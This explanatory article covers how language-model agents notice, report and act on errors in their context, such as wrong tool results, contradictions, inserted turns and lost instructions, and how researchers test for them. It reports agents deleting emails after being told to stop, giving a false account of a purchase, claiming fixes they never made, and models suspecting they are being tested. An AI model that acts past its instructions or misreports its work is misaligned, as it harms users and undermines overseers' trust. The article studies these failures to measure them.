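# Do language-model agents notice and report errors in the conversation they are given?

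## What an agent is given, and how it can be wrong

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to produce text, uses other software to carry out tasks such as ordering groceries, booking travel, sorting mail or editing files. The model works from a transcript, which contains the developers' instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and the output of the other software. It has no direct view of the shop or the mailbox. All the text available to the model when it produces its next reply is called its context.

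Any part of an agent's context can be wrong. A shop can confirm the wrong item, a user can misremember an earlier request, and software can cut a message that still mattered. Researchers test whether models notice such errors and whether they tell the user. These tests differ from tests of world knowledge because the evidence of the error is usually a few lines earlier in the conversation. They bear on situational tracking, the ability to keep an up-to-date account of what people have asked, said and done, and to check new events against it.

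In an invented five-line transcript, a user asks an assistant to order a vegetarian lasagne, but the shop's reply confirms a beef one.

| Line | Who wrote it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer of the app | Instructions to order food for the user, and a description of an ordering tool |
| 2 | The user | A request for one vegetarian lasagne at seven |
| 3 | The model | A message to the ordering tool: vegetarian lasagne, quantity 1, delivery 19:00 |
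| 4 | The shop's software | Order accepted: beef lasagne, quantity 1, delivery 19:00 |
| 5 | The model | A reply to the user: "Your lasagne will arrive at seven." |

The reply in line 5 is right that a lasagne will arrive at seven, but it doesn't say which kind. The model passed on the order correctly in line 3. The error entered in line 4, where the shop's software accepted the order without any warning. The quantity and time there are right, and the only sign of the error is the word "beef" where lines 2 and 3 have "vegetarian".

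### How a model works from a transcript

Each message in a transcript has a label, called a role, that indicates its source. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, lists five roles (OpenAI, 2025). System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person using it, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from a program. The application attaches the labels, and its developer can use the user role for any data they want to supply, so a "user" message may contain text that no user typed.

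Users typically see only their own messages, the assistant's replies and, in some products, the exchanges with tools. The person waiting for dinner may well see only lines 2 and 5. In that case, the model is the only party to the conversation that has both the order and the confirmation.

Chat models do not retain a conversation from one reply to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes the service as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full history with every request. A similar guide from OpenAI describes each request as independent. Both companies can also store the conversation so that the developer doesn't have to send it again, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input to each new reply. To write line 5, then, the model works from the text of lines 1 to 4. Line 3 is its only record of having ordered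 a vegetarian lasagne, and anyone who can edit the transcript can change that line.

Line 3 is a tool call, a request that the model sends to outside software, and line 4 is the tool result, the software's response. OpenAI's *Function calling*, another developer guide, divides the exchange into five steps. First, the application sends the model the conversation and a list of available tools. The model answers with the name of a tool and the details to pass to it. The application runs the tool, since the model cannot run anything itself, and then sends the result back to the model with the rest of the transcript. The model then writes its reply or makes another call. A long task may repeat these steps many times before the user sees a reply.

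The tool result reaches the model as text or structured data, in whatever format the developer chose. It also carries an identifier that links it to the call it answers. In the example, the identifier would match, which shows that line 4 is the answer to line 3 but not that the answer is right.

### The kinds of error

The lasagne is a case of **a tool result that does not match the request**. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) distinguishes a signalled failure, such as a timeout, where the response reports that the call did not succeed, from an unsignalled one, where the status looks like success but the content is empty, cut short, corrupted or otherwise unusable. Plainer names for the two are explicit failure and silent failure. The paper also defines validity relative to the query. If *q* is what the user asked and *z* is what the tool returned, then *V<sub>q</sub>*(*z*) = 1 when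 *z* contains valid and usable data for *q*, and 0 otherwise. So the same confirmation can be valid for one customer and a failure for the next. The beef lasagne is a silent failure in which nothing is blank or garbled, so someone who saw only line 4 could not detect the error.

A context can also hold **a later statement that contradicts an earlier one**. For example, the user gives a house number as 14 and, twenty messages later, as 41. Contradictions are hard to handle because many are legitimate changes of mind. Under the Model Spec, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one of the same authority, so the user can change the order by writing "make it beef after all". The shop cannot change it this way, because tool messages have no authority of their own under the same rules. Conflicting facts are harder to resolve. The later house number may be a correction, a typo or a different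 delivery address, so a careful assistant would ask.

**A false claim about what was said** is an error about the conversation itself. For example, after delivery the user complains that they asked for two lasagnes, but they asked for one in line 2. The model can settle the matter if it checks the transcript instead of simply apologising. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in August 2026 partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Agents make such claims too. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor, Matt Smith, whose agent bought 72 eggs. When Smith asked why, the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of the shopping list. Smith replied that the list had no line for eggs. The false explanation then became part of the context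 for whatever the agent wrote next.

The error can also be in **an altered earlier reply**. Developers can write assistant messages themselves, as both Anthropic and OpenAI state in their documentation. An inserted turn is text that appears in the transcript as the model's own words, although the model did not write it. It is also called a prefill, though Anthropic uses that word only for text in the last position, which the model then continues. Anthropic's models newer than the Claude 4.5 generation do not accept this kind of prefill, but developers can still write earlier assistant messages. Most uses are harmless, such as fixing the format of an answer. But if someone changes line 3 so that the model appears to have ordered beef, lines 3 and 4 then agree with each other, the mistake looks like the model's own, and only the user's request conflicts with them.

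The last kind is **something missing**. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long conversations exceed it. ChatGPT then drops part of the history but tries to keep the newest and most relevant material. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that the user may not know which parts the model still has. Other systems use compaction, which replaces older text with a shorter version.

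Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, ran into this in February 2026 with an agent called OpenClaw. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. The agent kept deleting emails while she repeatedly messaged it to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that she had to run to the computer to halt it.

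Unlike the other errors, missing text may leave the agent with nothing to notice. If line 2 is missing from the lasagne transcript, the agent can still catch the mistake by comparing lines 3 and 4. If line 3 is missing too, a confirmation for beef lasagne is consistent with everything that remains, so an agent that says nothing has not overlooked any evidence. At most, one could ask it to point out the gap, for instance that it has a confirmation for an order it has no record of placing.

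### Four steps between the order and the dinner

Research on people who supervise automated systems distinguishes failing to notice a malfunction from failing to respond to it, as *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) points out in its study of tool faults. The same distinction is useful for language models, and it can be made finer. In the lasagne example, the agent has to retain the order, notice the mismatch, report it and act on it. The user can receive the same sentence whichever of these steps fails.

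Retention means being able to use the current version of a fact stated earlier in the context. When the shop's confirmation comes in, the model needs the word "vegetarian" from line 2. If forty messages about seating plans and wine follow that line, the model may fail to use the word even though it is still in the context. It then accepts a beef lasagne as the one the user wanted and tells the user, "Your lasagne will arrive at seven."

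Another agent retains the order perfectly and never compares it with the shop's confirmation. It could correctly state both what the user wanted and what the shop confirmed, but it treats an accepted order as a finished job and writes that the lasagne will arrive at seven. This agent has not noticed the error. Noticing means responding differently to a context because it contains an error, whether or not the model reports it. A model that adds a caveat to every order has not noticed anything about this one, so a test also has to count false alarms.

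Reporting means telling the user that something is wrong. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but users may not see it. OpenAI, for example, does not show it to them, except possibly as a summary. An agent might note in its reasoning that the shop has confirmed beef, guess that the shop's product names are unreliable, and tell the user only that the lasagne will arrive at seven. Even if the guess is sensible, the agent has not reported the problem to the user, who could have settled the question in a second.

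Acting is whatever the agent does about the problem. An agent might notice the beef and order a vegetarian lasagne, but never cancel the old order, and then send its usual sentence. At seven, two lasagnes arrive and the card has been charged twice. An agent that reports the problem can still fail to fix it. It may write that it has corrected the order when the transcript contains no second tool call, and an agent that had corrected the order could use exactly the same words.

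An agent could also tell the user that the lasagne will arrive at seven after cancelling the beef, ordering the vegetarian dish and receiving a proper confirmation. Someone who reads only the final message therefore cannot tell which step failed, or whether any did. This matters because different failures need different fixes. Repeating the order just before the shop's confirmation may help a model that had lost track of it, but it would not help one that noticed the beef and did not report it.

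### Buying, booking and editing

A user can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but agents often act before the user can check. The Model Spec warns that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse. If an airline's system returns a booking for the 21st when the agent requested the 12th, the agent may be able to correct it immediately at no charge, but a traveller who discovers the error at the airport cannot.

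When an agent works on files, one missed result can affect every later step. *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, concerns Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI. The product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that the assistant tried to create a folder, the command failed, and the assistant carried on as though the folder existed. It then moved files there one after another, which overwrote all but one of them. Attempts to undo the damage reportedly failed. The later commands would have made sense if the folder had existed, so the error came from a single earlier result.

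Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that more people are asking agents to shop for them, and that it is still unclear who should be liable for a rogue purchase. For now, the user may well have to pay. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* explains that banks tend to treat an agent's purchase as one the customer authorised, much as if the customer had lent someone a card. In Britain, the consumer regulator's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (Competition and Markets Authority, 2026), holds a business responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal.

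According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card provider that offers protection against an agent's mistaken purchases, although the company's own page describes the scheme as still to come. Under the conditions in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the customer must have authorised a registered agent, and the agent must send American Express an authenticated record of what the customer meant to buy. In the lasagne example, this record would put a copy of line 2 outside the transcript, where neither compaction nor an edited reply could affect it.

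## How to test whether a model notices

An agent's last message does not show which of the four steps failed, so researchers plant an error in the context. They then know what the agent could have noticed, and they can compare its behaviour in the same conversation with and without the error.

### One error and a matched control

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) first runs an agent with its tools working normally and records every tool result. It then runs the agent again on the recorded results, with exactly one of them changed. For the lasagne order, this would give two transcripts that differ in one word of the shop's confirmation, "vegetarian" or "beef", so a consistent difference in the agent's behaviour must come from that word. The recording covers only the requests made in the first run. If the agent makes a new one, such as trying to cancel the beef lasagne, it goes to the live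 tool.

The version without the error is the clean control. Researchers use it to count false alarms, where the agent reports a problem with a correct order.

The agent also needs some way to find the truth. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) asked agents questions about small data tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. Their software altered the tool's answer before it reached the agent but left the table unchanged, so an agent that checked the table again could find the right store. A scripted check showed that the altered answer changed the conclusion in 119 of 131 tasks, and that the right answer could be recovered from the original table in all 119.

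Planted errors should vary in how easy they are to see. A shop could confirm a garden rake, a beef lasagne, or a "classic lasagne", which usually contains meat but doesn't say so. *GeoContext* (2026), a study of models that check claims about where a photo was taken, uses false locations at different distances from the true one to find the distance in metres below which a model cannot reliably tell them apart. Tests that use only easy errors are less informative. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to tell word pairs they had imagined from pairs they had been given. Every model recognised nearly all the imagined pairs, so their scores differed only in false alarms.

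What the researchers record also matters. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Obada Kraishan recorded separately whether the agent treated a tool result as a problem, whether it changed its next action, whether the task still ended correctly, and whether the agent kept calling the same tool. The first measure depends on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed the error but didn't mention it counts as not having noticed. Tao and Yin also look at what the agent does. If it looks up the order again after the altered result but not in the clean control, it has probably noticed something, even if it never tells the user. They separately count agents that checked but still gave the wrong answer.

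### Found when asked, or raised unasked

The easiest test is to show the model the transcript and ask, "Was anything wrong?" But asking this signals that there may be an error and prompts the model to look for it, whereas a user who is unaware of the error would have no reason to ask.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, measured how much an instruction to check for errors changes the result. They wrote flaws into 1,200 mathematics problems. In one, 10% of a library's books are in German, but a later sentence puts the figure at 20%. Each model received the flawed problems with and without the instruction. OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out the flaw in 4.0% of cases without it and 74.2% with it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 36.2% to 69.8%. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows why prompted and unprompted tests are not interchangeable. The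 prompted test would have put o4-mini slightly ahead, although Claude was about nine times as likely to raise the flaw unasked.

Those rates cover only flawed problems, so they don't show how often the instruction made a model object to a sound one. Warnings can cause such false alarms. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models recognise earlier replies that someone else wrote for them, and found that warning the models beforehand increased both correct detections and false alarms on untouched replies. People also raise false alarms. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) asked participants whether a model's written reasoning contained an error. Of those shown reasoning in which a model and two human checkers had found no errors, 15.5% said it contained one.

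The wording of the question also matters. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 16 models whether using a certain tool was a wise choice, and then whether it was a mistake. Most tended not to endorse the tool under either wording, but the answers of four mainly reflected a bias towards the word "No". A more forceful instruction may replace one failure with another. In *PremiseSQL* (2026), models answered database questions that rested on faulty premises. Stronger instructions to criticise the premises made the models less likely to fill gaps silently, but a larger share of the remaining failures then came from reading too much into limited evidence.

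Researchers can still learn from the direct question by asking it in a copy of the transcript after the agent has finished. If the model names the beef, it had the order available and could compare it with the confirmation, so it probably failed to check or report the error. If it can't name the beef, it may have lost track of the order.

### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Suppose a shop gets 100 orders wrong and 100 right, and an agent handles all 200. The agent flags an order by telling the user that something may be wrong. It flags 60 of the wrong orders and 25 of the right ones, so its hit rate *H* is 0.60 and its false-alarm rate *F* is 0.25. These numbers are invented, but they are close to those in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, where agents treated 58.8% of silently corrupted results and 26.8% of sound ones as problems.

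Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong orders flagged and the share of right orders left alone:

(0.60 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.675

Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of order equal weight, however many there are of each, so guessing scores 0.5. It doesn't show whether an agent acts too rarely or too often. Dong and colleagues give the example of two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to use a tool. Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most questions, including many that didn't need it.

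Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates ability from eagerness. It assumes that the agent has some level of suspicion about each order and flags the order if that level passes a threshold. The levels for right orders form a bell curve, and those for wrong orders form a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

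*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = 0.253 − (−0.674) ≈ 0.93

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] = −½ (0.253 − 0.674) ≈ 0.21

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area below it. A *d′* of 0.93 means a typical wrong order looks a little less than one standard deviation more suspicious to the agent than a typical right one, so the two curves overlap a good deal. The positive criterion means the threshold is slightly above the midpoint between the curves, so the agent leans towards saying nothing.

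| Agent | Wrong orders flagged | Right orders flagged | Balanced accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent above | 60 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.675 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| A more suspicious agent | 75 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.675 | 0.93 | −0.21 |
| An agent that flags everything | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.5 | 0 | −2.58 |

The more suspicious agent catches 15 more wrong orders only because it has a lower threshold for flagging. It is no better at telling wrong orders from right ones. The agent that flags everything has a perfect hit rate but can't tell them apart at all. Because *z*(1) is infinite, its row needs the standard correction of adding half to the number of flags and one to the number of orders, so 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses the same correction.

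The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much they cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, gives the standard rule. The agent should flag an order when the evidence is at least *β*\* times as likely to come from a wrong order as from a right one, where

*β*\* = (probability of a right order / probability of a wrong order) × (stakes on a right order / stakes on a wrong order)

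The stakes are the difference in value between handling an order properly and mishandling it. If one order in 100 is wrong, and the stakes are 20 times as high on a wrong order, *β*\* is 99 × 1/20, or about 5. The example agent flags at a much lower ratio, about 1.2. In 10,000 real orders it would flag 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 2,475 of the 9,900 right ones, so only about one flag in 42 would be justified. An agent that seems to flag slightly too rarely in a test where half the orders are wrong could therefore flag too often in a real shop.

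If the agent gives each order a suspicion score, researchers can plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold for flagging an order. The area under the resulting curve is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong order has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. If three wrong orders score 80, 60 and 30 and two right ones score 50 and 20, the wrong order scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Under the bell-curve assumption, the example agent's *d′* corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74. Like *d′*, the AUROC does not depend on where the agent sets its own threshold, so an agent could have an AUROC of 1 and still never tell a user about a wrong order.

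### When a model marks the replies

Researchers have to decide whether each reply flags the error. For example, "Your beef lasagne will arrive at seven" mentions the wrong dish but doesn't say that it's wrong. Studies can produce thousands of replies, so researchers often have a second language model, called a judge, make these decisions.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the judge saw one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, but not whether the result contained a planted error. It sorted the replies into those that showed no reaction, those that acknowledged a problem, and those that noticed something odd and explained it away. Kraishan then coded 100 trials by hand as a check. Agreement with the judge came to a Cohen's kappa of only 0.47. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

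*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the two agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. It is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements were replies that Kraishan read as acknowledging the problem and the judge read as explaining it away. With only two categories, whether or not the agent treated the result as a problem, kappa rose to 0.69, with raw agreement of 85.9% on 92 trials. The judge was reasonably good at telling whether an agent had objected, but not at telling what the agent had made of the problem.

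Judges agree more when they have a right answer to compare with. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, had two judges sort 216 runs into categories of behaviour, such as retry loops and fabrication. The judges chose the same category for 67% of runs, a kappa of 0.58. When they instead graded the final answers in the same runs against the known truth, as correct, fabricated or an honest failure, they agreed on 94%, a kappa of 0.91. This is strong evidence that the grading is consistent but weaker evidence that it is right, because both judges were Claude models and may make the same mistakes. The grades are also a poor measure of noticing, since an agent can reach the right answer without having seen the error.

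For *AgentCheck*, two people and a judge model labelled whether agents had detected a failure. The judge's labels agreed with each person's (kappa 0.78 and 0.72) about as well as the two people's labels agreed with each other (0.75). However, the judge's instructions stated that the tool had returned a faulty result, which may lead the judge to count a routine caveat as a detection. The same instructions also wouldn't work for a clean control, which has no faulty result.

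Researchers can partly correct for a judge's mistakes if people label a sample of the replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two rates for this. In a test of flagging, *q*<sub>1</sub> would be the share of real flags that the judge recognises, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the share of other replies that it correctly passes over. If the judge reports a flag in a fraction *p* of replies, the corrected rate is

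(*p* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)

Suppose both *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub> are 0.9 in the lasagne test. The correction raises the hit rate from 0.60 to 0.625, lowers the false-alarm rate from 0.25 to about 0.19, and raises *d′* from 0.93 to 1.21. The judge's mistakes had made the agent look less sensitive than it was. The correction becomes unstable when the judge is little better than chance, because the denominator approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against assuming that a judge makes the same mistakes on every model it marks.

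### What can spoil a test

Sometimes the planted error never reaches the agent. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the error in 118 of 2,100 runs. One kind of error, which cut tool results short, changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for instance because the result had only one row. The published rates include all these runs, so they probably understate the effect of errors that do reach the agent. Kraishan excluded such trials, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. The drawback is that the remaining trials depend partly on which tools the agent chose to call.

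Clean control trials, which have no planted error, may still contain errors of their own. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the simulated services sometimes refused a login or reported too little money in an account during these trials. Agents pointed out 90% of these problems. Because those reports were correct, the false-alarm rate of 26.8% covers only clean trials in which the tool call succeeded.

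The experimenters' software can also leave traces that reveal the error. An altered confirmation might have a different date format or a stray space, and the agent could react to that instead of to the beef. Wang and colleagues found hidden formatting tags in some of their transcripts, which one model cited as a clue. Experimenters can guard against this by using the same software to make an edit to the clean control that doesn't change its meaning, so that both versions carry the same traces.

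Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which should in theory make a model's output repeatable. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between repeated runs of the same set-up accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores, more than differences between set-ups did.

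Variation between runs can decide the result of a recovery test. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two runs without any planted error left the task in the same final state only 63.3% of the time. After a planted timeout, the agent matched its clean run in 59.6% of trials. Most of the mismatches after a timeout are therefore ordinary variation, but a comparison with a single clean run would blame the timeout for all of them. A small number of conversations adds further uncertainty. Even if every run were repeatable, a model that flagged the error in 60 of 100 conversations would have a result compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 69%.

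Finally, the model may suspect that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Fewer models raise the possibility unprompted. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, the visible reasoning showed this suspicion in 19% of single-turn episodes with a hazardous task and 6% of longer ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it was suspicious and 39% of the others.

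That gap doesn't prove that suspicion made the model more careful, since the same features of an episode could cause both the suspicion and the care. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct behaviour, but it carried out the instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes mixed evidence from experiments that manipulate suspicion directly. Some of these experiments changed how safely models behaved, but one that added or removed written suspicion in open-weight models had at most small effects on their answers.

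A clean control helps with suspicion that comes from the setting, such as an implausible shop name, because both versions share it, but it can't help when the planted error itself looks staged. An agent may flag a mistaken confirmation for a garden rake because it looks like a test, yet the same agent might miss a more plausible mistake, such as a confirmation for a beef lasagne.

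## Retaining earlier facts

An agent must retain the order to notice that the shop's confirmation doesn't match it. Retention takes more than one form. Suppose a user orders one vegetarian lasagne for delivery at seven, asks the driver to use the side door, and mentions that her father, who is coming to dinner, doesn't drink alcohol. She then moves the delivery to eight, and later to half past seven.

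If the driver asks which door to use, the agent has to find a fact that the user stated once. To confirm the time, it has to use the latest version of a fact that changed. Seven and eight are both still in the transcript as plausible wrong answers. If the user writes "add drinks for everyone", the agent has to apply what she said about her father, although nobody has mentioned it since and the request doesn't hint at it.

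### Old values that still count

*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studies what happens inside a model when a user changes a detail. In the test conversations, which are about restaurants, hotels and similar services, the model has to turn the user's wishes into a database query. The method needs access to a model's internals, so Dokme and Heck tested eight models with public weights, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. All eight are well behind the current frontier.

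An update does not remove the old value from the context, and the models kept a usable record of it. Dokme and Heck trained probes, simple classifiers that read a piece of information from a model's internal activations. At the place where the user had stated the old value, the probes picked it over the new one in 87% to 90% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is expected because later text cannot change what these models computed at an earlier position. It is harder to tell whether the old value still affects what the model does.

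Models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention, and the researchers masked chosen words in the conversation so that the model could not draw on them. They built 214 pairs of dialogues that contained the same two values in the same places and differed only in a closing message, which either kept the first value or replaced it. Masking the first value lowered the model's preference for it by 14.7 units of log-probability when the message kept it and by 6.3 when the message replaced it. The models therefore relied less on a value after it was replaced, but still used it.

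The discount also seemed to fade. Right after an update, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the old mention. People often repeat the new value in later messages, and the researchers left those repetitions visible, so this result doesn't mean that the models had gone back to the old value.

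The most direct evidence comes from errors that the models made on their own. Dokme and Heck ran two of the smaller models, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, through 6,000 simulated tasks each. When the visible text included both an old and a new value stated by the user, Qwen-7B used only the old one in 29 of 753 queries (about 4%) and Llama-8B in 121 of 884 (about 14%). The researchers then replayed each error with some words masked and counted how often the model now used the current value. They excluded one Qwen-7B error because it had no unrelated value to mask.

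| Words masked | Qwen-7B errors repaired | Llama-8B errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| The old value | 17 of 28 | 47 of 121 |
| An unrelated value | 3 of 28 | 9 of 121 |
| Random words | 3 of 28 | 8 of 121 |
| The current value | 0 of 28 | 1 of 121 |

Masking the old value fixed far more errors than masking something else, so the old value was helping to cause them. Among queries the models had answered correctly, masking the old value caused errors on only 2 of 692 for Qwen-7B and 9 of 702 for Llama-8B, while masking the current value caused errors on 90% and 84%.

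Dokme and Heck conclude that old values cause some of these errors, but they deny that this explains conversational failures in general. Their earlier comparison of current and superseded values doesn't identify a separate mechanism that tracks which facts still hold. Masking helps diagnose the errors, but a product couldn't use it to fix them, because the researchers relied on annotations to find the words to mask. Four other models made only five to nine such errors each, too few to draw conclusions from. Masking left 11 errors in one of the two main models and 74 in the other.

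Larger models did better. A stricter test used matched pairs of dialogues with opposite correct answers, and a model passed a pair only if it picked the current value in both dialogues. Qwen-7B passed 3% of pairs and Llama-70B passed 72%.

### What the memory benchmarks find

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, cover newer models and longer conversations, though they show only the models' answers. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, early 2025) contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has nut allergies and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. Other conversations test whether a model keeps to an instruction from the first message, returns to the right earlier version of a document, or stands by its own correct answer when the user contradicts it. The best model at the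 time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41.4%. The score was low partly because the researchers kept only conversations that at least three of six leading models had failed.

Later the same year, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, built 100 synthetic conversations of about 100,000 to 10 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. They wrote 20 questions for each conversation and marked the answers from 0 to 1 against a checklist. With the whole conversation in context, four models that are now old averaged 0.24 to 0.28 at the shortest length and 0.19 to 0.26 at a million tokens. The questions covered ten abilities, and the models did worst at detecting and reconciling contradictory statements. No model scored above 0.06 on this at any length, even with an added memory system, while scores for recalling details reached 0.61. The absolute scores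 are weak evidence about today's models, but the gap is informative because detecting contradictions is the tested ability closest to noticing an error.

*MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies memory tasks by what the user does with a fact. The user may state it, correct it, ask the assistant to forget it, or leave clues from which to infer it, and some conversations combine several of these. Each of the benchmark's 2,006 questions appears in two settings. In the short setting, the model receives only the relevant conversation, about 2,600 tokens on average. In the long setting, the researchers scatter the same material through unrelated conversations, for a total of about 61,000 tokens. They also add misleading passages that resemble the real evidence but don't change any fact.

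Seven models answered 79% to 92% of the questions correctly in the short setting and 66% to 81% in the long one. Corrected facts were not consistently harder than facts stated once. In the long setting, GPT-4o scored 87% on facts stated once and 80% on corrected facts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81% and 84%. The models gave an outdated value in only 2% to 4% of the long-setting answers to which the measure applied.

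The seven models struggled to reconstruct a sequence of changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93% of these questions correctly in the short setting and 60% in the long one, where the other six models managed 21% to 46%. All seven were better at choosing the right value from a set of candidates, which they did in 88% to 98% of long-setting questions. The order of changes matters when an agent has to check a confirmation. If the user asks for delivery at eight and then changes it to half past seven, the shop's confirmation of eight is wrong, although it would have been correct before the change.

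Some products store past conversations outside the context and retrieve only the parts that seem relevant, which can help or hurt performance. GPT-4.1-mini scored 80% with the full history, 85% when a search tool supplied entire past sessions, and 62% when it supplied single exchanges. A correction such as "make it half past seven" is hard to interpret without the surrounding messages. Two commercial-style memory systems, MemOS and Mem0, scored 79% and 54%, but MemOS shares an author with the benchmark. The judge model also adds some noise to the scores, which Hao and colleagues cite as one reason DeepSeek-V4-Flash appeared to do slightly better in the long setting than in the short one.

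*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, includes the strongest models in these tests. It covers 22 model configurations, run between May and July 2026. Its 209 tasks last 12 to 76 turns and come in six kinds. In one, a user remarks that the sofa is covered in cat hair and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers for the home. The model should leave out lilies and other flowers poisonous to cats. In another, the user revises prices, dates or budgets many times and then asks for a final plan. A third ends with a short question such as "Does it still go that way?", where "it" refers to something mentioned much earlier.

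Most scores in this benchmark are the percentage of requirements that an answer meets, weighted by importance. The last column of the table gives the share of answers, across all six kinds of task, that meet every requirement.

| Model | Applying a fact unasked | Using the latest version | Resolving a distant "it" | Every requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.2 | 84.9 | 69.0 | 41.1 |
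| Grok 4.5 | 48.9 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 39.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.0 | 80.2 | 73.9 | 35.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 53.8 | 76.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.2 | 74.9 | 67.9 | 30.4 |
| Average of all 22 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 49.5 | 23.6 |

The best result, 41.1%, is close to the best result on MultiChallenge 18 months earlier. This doesn't mean that models haven't improved. Ye and colleagues chose their tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for difficulty, so their scores, like those on MultiChallenge, don't show how often models fail in everyday conversations. Models released since the summer may also do better.

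Of the six kinds of task, applying a fact that nobody asks about had the lowest average score, both across all 22 configurations and among the top seven. The marking exaggerates the gap, because an answer that recommends lilies to a cat owner scores zero whatever else it gets right, whereas a plan with an outdated price loses only the marks for that price. These tasks also need outside knowledge. In one, Grok 4.5 remembered the cat and left out lilies, but recommended other flowers that are poisonous to cats. Even so, applying such facts and reconstructing a sequence of changes are probably the weakest kinds of retention in current models.

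### The effect of a model's own earlier replies

The agent may have written "eight o'clock" in three replies before the user moves her delivery to half past seven, and those replies are part of the context for its next one. Ye and colleagues tested the effect of earlier replies on 17 of the configurations by keeping the user's messages and changing the assistant's. In one version, each model wrote its own replies. In another, it received replies written by GPT-5.5, and in the last, it received the user's messages with no real replies in between.

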